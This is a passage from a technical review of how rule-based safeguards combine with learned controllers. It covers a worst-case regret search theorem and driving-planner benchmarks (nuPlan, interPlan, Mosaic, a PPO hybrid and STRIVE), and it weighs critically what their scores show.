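$$R(\tilde e) \ge \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the search may fall short of the highest measurable regret, and $\delta$ is how far the practical reference may fall short of the best one in the true worst scenario.

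The proof has three steps. First, a weaker reference can only lower the measured regret, so the true regret at $\tilde e$ is at least the measured regret there. Second, the measured regret at $\tilde e$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below the highest measured regret, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ below the measured regret in the true worst scenario. Third, the measured regret in that scenario is at most $\delta$ below the true worst regret.

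Suppose the search finds a regret of 60, with $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 10$. The worst regret is then between 60 and 75. But if nobody knows $\varepsilon$, the testers can conclude only that the worst regret is at least 60, which any scenario with a regret of 60 would prove, however they found it.

In practice, nobody knows $\varepsilon$. The paper presents the theorem as conditional and does not claim that a reinforcement-learning search meets the condition. Other evidence suggests that such searches can miss worse cases. Chen and colleagues found that a bandwidth trace designed against one controller sometimes hurt a second controller more than one designed against the second. A small regret after the third round therefore does not put an upper bound on the remaining failures.

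Even the lower bound requires accurate measurement. Network emulators give slightly different results on each run, so the highest score in a long search is probably partly luck. Ahmed and colleagues found that the apparent worst case usually scored lower when they tested it again. They now reserve a tenth of the computing time to retest the 25 leading candidates.

The theorem also doesn't cover scenarios in which every reference does badly, because regret is small there. This matters even with good heuristics, since Ahmed and colleagues found conditions in which BBR's throughput was 79% below the available bandwidth.

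### What a safety-critical plant would need

REGUARD's tests measure network performance, where a failure means a stalled video, a slow transfer or a late job. In a chemical plant or an aircraft, one failure can be irreversible yet barely change a total score that covers hours of good operation. The search should therefore target scenarios where the policy breaks a safety limit and the reference does not.

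*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes such a search for aircraft collision avoidance. The search covered 2,700 encounters between pairs of aircraft, looking for near mid-air collisions that happened with the newer ACAS X but not with the older TCAS. All the cases it found were rare in actual operation, such as an aircraft turning while climbing very fast.

Engineers would also have to keep the scenarios in which every reference fails. A regret search discards them, but the plant may be able to avoid them by acting earlier or operating within tighter limits. Recent driving research checks separately whether a scenario is survivable. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses the vehicles' physical limits, and *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses a rule-based expert with perfect perception and precise control. If the expert succeeds, the crash was avoidable in principle, though perhaps not with the car's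 own sensors.

The learned rules are only heuristics. A rule that wrongly increases the control action may lengthen a queue in a network, but it could overheat a reactor in a plant. A fixed correction may also be too small to prevent an accident. Engineers would therefore need to pass the rules' output through a verified action filter.

The rules would also need separate tests against false readings, because REGUARD's search changes network conditions but does not falsify what the controller observes.

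## Driving: do the gains survive unfamiliar scenarios?

Combining rules with a learned planner still helps in unfamiliar driving scenarios, but every planner's score falls sharply there. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed. Most of the learned planners below imitate recorded human drivers, so their results are evidence about combining rules with learning, not about reinforcement learning itself. The exceptions are a PPO policy and GIGAFLOW, both trained by reinforcement learning among simulated copies of themselves.

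### An early fallback layer on city streets

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, combined a neural network with a rule-based fallback layer. The network learned from 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The layer checks each trajectory (a planned path with speeds) that the network proposes:

- Can the car physically follow it, within limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes)?
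- Does it obey traffic lights, stop signs and right of way, and stay on the road?
- Does it keep clear of the predicted positions of other road users?

If a trajectory fails the safety layer's checks, the layer generates alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. It executes the alternative closest to the network's proposal that passes the same checks, so it is an action filter that approximates projection.

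| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The last row counts scenes in which the car falls behind the recorded human driver and is more than 5 metres per second slower. Vitelli and colleagues consider this extra passivity necessary to reduce collisions. The count doesn't measure how long the car held up traffic.

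With the layer on, collisions stayed close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. The low collision rate therefore came mostly from the rules. Vitelli and colleagues didn't test the fallback's lane-following rules alone, so the table doesn't show what the network adds to them.

The layer also let some failures through. In one simulated case, the network had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about distance from the lane boundary, and by the time it intervened it could no longer keep a comfortable gap.

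In road tests, the system drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. The tests showed that the system could work with real sensors and how often the fallback intervened on real roads, but they were too short to measure the collision rate. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would drive 150 miles without a collision about half the time.

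### PDM-Closed and the nuPlan test

nuPlan is a simulator that recreates scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and the planner receives an accurate map and the recorded positions of other road users. In the reactive version, the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard rule for keeping a safe distance:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\bigr).$$

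Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the desired gap and $a$ the maximum acceleration. With $\delta = 4$, a car at half its target speed and twice the desired gap accelerates at about 69% of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to $s^*$, the car brakes gently.

Scores run from 0 to 100. Each scenario's score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, but causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces it to zero. Researchers mostly use a set of 1,118 scenarios called Val14.

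Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that works as follows:

1. Find the centre line of the lanes along the route.
2. Use IDM to generate 15 trajectories, from five target speeds and three positions (on the centre line, or a metre to either side).
3. Predict the movement of other road users by assuming that they keep their present speed and direction.
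4. Simulate each trajectory and score it for rule compliance, progress and comfort.
5. Follow the best one, or brake if it would lead to a collision within two seconds.

PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, scored 92 on the reactive test, compared with 77 for plain IDM and 72 for the best learned planner in the study.

PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned component to PDM-Closed, scores almost the same. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.12 for PDM-Closed and 92.11 for PDM-Hybrid. On interPlan, the harder test described below, they score 41.23 and 41.61.

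PDM-Hybrid's network can't affect the driving, so these results don't show that learning is useless. The network adjusts only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's steering controller uses only the first two seconds. Dauner and colleagues added the network to predict where a human would drive, which the 2023 nuPlan contest also scored, and it raised that score from 42 to 84. When they let it adjust the whole trajectory, the driving score dropped from 92 to 58.

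### Every planner falls on interPlan

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built the interPlan benchmark by adding obstacles, vehicles and pedestrians to nuPlan scenes or by changing the car's destination. It has 80 scenarios, ten each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked cars to edge around, parked cars to overtake, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The score also counts completed lane changes and is zero if the car gets stuck behind an obstacle.

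The planners in the table did not train on these scenarios, and PDM-Closed's rules were written before the benchmark. The scores in the first four rows come from Le Large and colleagues, and those in the last two come from Hallgarten and colleagues.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan, reactive | interPlan | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 41 | 45% |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 | 40% |
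| FlowDrive | Learned | 85 | 37 | 43% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82 | 25 | 30% |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 34% |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 15% |

PDM-Closed lost 51 points and the four learned planners lost between 48 and 64, so its drop is not evidence that rules generalise worse than learning. It still had the highest interPlan score of the six planners.

However, that score overstates its ability. In the 30 lane-change scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 62 at every traffic level but never reached the lane it needed. It earned those points by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane, and they make up more than half of its total. A version of IDM that can change lanes reached the right lane in 52% of these scenarios but collided in 20%. Its overall score was 31, the same as plain IDM's. A passive planner can thus score as high on interPlan as one that attempts the task.

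Some of the fall may come from manoeuvres that PDM-Closed lacks. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended PDM-Closed with lane changes, a new route search at every step, permission to break some road rules briefly when the way is blocked, and candidate trajectories taken from recorded driving. The resulting planner, RAD, scored 72 on interPlan. Adding a planner based on a language model, which scored 40 alone, raised this to 74. With 80 scenarios, that two-point gain is equivalent to solving fewer than two more of them.

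Most of PDM-Closed's fall therefore seems to come from missing manoeuvres. But interPlan is a less independent test of RAD than of PDM-Closed, because Ghosh and colleagues had the benchmark when they wrote RAD's new rules and tried some of them on similar scenarios outside the final test. They argue that RAD is not overfitted, since it scores 92.31 on Val14 against 92.12 for PDM-Closed. Another table in the same paper gives PDM-Closed 93.20, which would put it ahead. Val14 also tests ordinary driving, so it can't show how the new rules would cope with a different kind of obstruction.

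### Mosaic: checking and choosing between two planners

Mosaic, the system built by Le Large and colleagues, combines PDM-Closed with an extended version of FlowDrive that includes some rule-based post-processing. At each step, both planners propose a trajectory. A shared verifier rejects any that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, and a scoring rule chooses between those that remain:

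$$S = S_{\text{coll}}\, S_{\text{road}}\, S_{\text{dir}}\, G_{\text{prog}} \cdot \frac{7 S_{\text{ttc}} + 5 S_{\text{prog}} + 2 S_{\text{comf}}}{14}.$$

All terms lie between 0 and 1. The first three penalise collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic, and $G_{\text{prog}}$ penalises standing still. The fraction combines time to collision, progress and comfort. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.5 for time to collision, another scores 0.7 for progress, and both score 1 on everything else. Their totals are 0.75 and 0.89, so Mosaic selects the second, which is slower but safer.

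If both trajectories fail verification, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared. Mosaic does not verify this emergency stop, so it is a heuristic design without a safety proof.

Mosaic scored 94.18 on the reactive nuPlan test and 54.10 on interPlan. It had 16 at-fault collisions on nuPlan, compared with 25 for each original planner. The ablation separates the effect of verification from that of choosing between planners.

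| Version | Score on Val14 | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| Extended FlowDrive, original | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no verification | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with shared verifier | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| Extended FlowDrive with shared verifier | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Full Mosaic | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The fall in collisions comes from the verifier and the emergency brake. With both added, either planner alone is about as safe as the full system. The original planners had a similar check, but it worked only below 5 metres per second and braked at 4.05 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, the original brake needs about 12.3 metres to stop the car and the new one about 6.3. Le Large and colleagues changed both the speed limit on the check and the braking force, so the ablation can't show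 which mattered more.

Choosing between planners raised the score by a further 0.81 points over the better single planner and cut zero scores from 23 to 17. It also avoided needless stops, because at least one planner failed verification on 0.70% of steps but both failed on only 0.12%. The car therefore had an alternative to emergency braking in about five out of six steps where a planner failed. The choice was sometimes wrong, and in four of the 14 scenario types Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points below the better planner.

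The ablation covers only Val14, so the larger gain on interPlan is harder to explain. At accident sites, each planner alone scored zero, while Mosaic scored 29.8, presumably because switching between the planners brought the car into positions from which it could get past the accident. There are ten such scenarios, so Mosaic's score is equivalent to solving about three of them.

More than half of Mosaic's ten-point lead over the extended FlowDrive comes from lane changes in medium and heavy traffic, where Mosaic scored 62 and 63 and FlowDrive scored 41 and 39. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, scored almost the same as Mosaic, so Mosaic may have gained these points by staying in its lane. Its published scores don't include how often it reached the correct lane.

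### The remaining collisions and the constant-velocity forecast

Le Large and colleagues inspected all 16 remaining collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them, because five scenarios began during a collision or too late to prevent one, and five involved false or unstable detections in the recordings. The other vehicle was at fault in two more, and the last four came from perception noise and the limits of the forecast.

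Hallgarten and colleagues had found similar problems in Val14. They examined 51 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty were simulation failures, and eight involved unrealistically dangerous driving by other cars. Val14 can therefore show little difference in safety between good planners.

The forecast matters more outside the benchmark. Like PDM-Closed, Mosaic's verifier assumes that every road user will keep the same speed and direction. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second and starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared. Over the next two seconds it will travel 18 metres, but the verifier will forecast 30. The verifier could then accept a trajectory that ends in the 12 metres between the car's actual and forecast positions. It repeats its check at every step and will soon detect the lower speed, but by then there may be too little room to stop.

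Because PDM-Closed uses the same forecast, the verifier can't catch mistakes that the forecast causes. A forecast that allows for braking or turning would catch more of them, but it would also reject more harmless trajectories and make the car more passive. nuPlan's score would only partly penalize that passivity. Stopping reduces progress, but if another car rear-ends the braking car, the collision normally doesn't count as the planner's fault.

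### Scoring with the benchmark's own criteria

PDM-Closed's scoring rule closely resembles nuPlan's metric, and Mosaic's also draws on it. These planners in effect choose trajectories by an estimate of their own test score, whereas an imitation planner learns to copy human drivers, who don't optimise that score. Choosing trajectories this way is reasonable if the metric captures good driving, but it gives the rule-based scorer an advantage that may disappear under another metric.

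Halving or doubling Mosaic's weights for time to collision and progress kept its nuPlan score between 93.85 and 94.18, so the result doesn't depend on tuning those weights precisely. But this isn't an independent check of Mosaic's performance, because every version scored trajectories on the same criteria as the benchmark. interPlan isn't an independent check either, because it changes the scenes but keeps most of nuPlan's metric.

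Two other studies suggest that such planners are partly fitted to the benchmark. *CoPlanner* (2025) reports that its PDM-style scorer had less of an advantage on scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed did badly in them. *nuPlan-R* (2025) uses a learned model instead of IDM to drive the surrounding cars, and both rule-based and hybrid planners scored lower than in the original test.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 57.25 on interPlan for a learned planner, which would beat Mosaic's 54.10. But it lists Diffusion Planner at 52.90, while Le Large and colleagues and *ExecDiffuser* (2026) both report 24.71 for that same planner. ExecDiffuser's own learned planner scored 38.35.

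### Adding a reinforcement-learning policy to PDM-Closed

The most direct evidence on reinforcement learning comes from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* by Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), who trained a driving policy with PPO and used it as a backup for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its trajectories score zero, meaning that each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The controller then simulates the policy's highest-ranked actions for one second and takes the best.

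They tested the rules alone, the policy alone and the hybrid on nuPlan, interPlan and two new sets of 1,000 scenarios, one chosen for difficult interactions and the other at random. On the new sets, they ran the tests with eight kinds of surrounding traffic, including the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), recorded drivers, and aggressive and cautious learned drivers. The table shows the average score across all eight for each new set.

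| Test | PDM-Closed | PPO policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, reactive | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| interPlan | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| New interactive scenarios | 20.0 | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| New random scenarios | 57.2 | 56.8 | 64.8 |

The hybrid barely beat the better of its two parts on the established tests, but it led by about eight points on both sets of new ones. It led in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenario set and traffic. The exception was interactive driving among cautious cars, where it scored 39.1 and the policy 40.1, a difference well within the variation between training runs. PDM-Closed scored only 8.4 there because cars that kept giving way blocked its path and it could not negotiate its way through.

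Some of the hybrid's gain may come from scoring the policy's actions, a step the policy alone did not have. That scoring also uses the new benchmark's formula, which gives the hybrid the same advantage PDM-Closed has on nuPlan.

The policy had also overfitted to its training partners. It almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher in IDM traffic. Longer training, up to 100 billion steps, did not close the gap. Adding rules lowered the collision rate but did not make the policy itself more general.

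Reinforcement learning can also do well on nuPlan without added rules. GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 on the reactive test, 0.4 points below Mosaic, although it never trained on nuPlan data. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, its training covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and varied the reward from driver to driver, which exposed the policy to many driving styles. Le Large and colleagues list no interPlan score for GIGAFLOW.

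### Tuning rules on hard scenarios

Engineers can also generate hard scenarios and tune the rules on them. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called STRIVE, which starts from a recorded scene and changes the other vehicles' movements until one of them collides with the planner's car. A learned traffic model keeps the movements plausible. A second search then looks for a path that avoids the collision, and the researchers discard the scenario if it finds none.

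They tuned a rule-based planner and tested it on held-out scenarios of both kinds.

| Tuning | Collisions in ordinary scenarios | Collisions in hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary and hard scenarios together | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Two sets of parameters with a learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Tuning on ordinary and hard scenarios together helped in the hard ones but made ordinary driving worse, because one set of parameters had to serve both. It also made collisions in hard scenarios more severe, raising the average impact speed from 10.5 to 13.9 metres per second. With the learned switch, a network that chooses between the parameter sets based on the last two seconds of traffic, the average was 10.9.

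The safest version depends on how common hard scenarios are. By these collision rates, tuning on both kinds is safer than ordinary tuning only if more than about 7.5% of scenarios are hard, far more than a car would normally meet. The learned switch is safer than ordinary tuning however common hard scenarios are, and safer than tuning on both kinds until about a third of scenarios are hard.

The hard test scenarios came from searching for weaknesses in the planner before it was improved, so a new search might find others. Better switching would not have helped much. An ideal switch, which changed parameters two seconds before each known collision, also left a collision rate of 54.3%. In most of the head-on and rear-end scenarios, every parameter setting that Rempe and colleagues tried led to a collision, because this planner, like PDM-Closed, could not change lanes.
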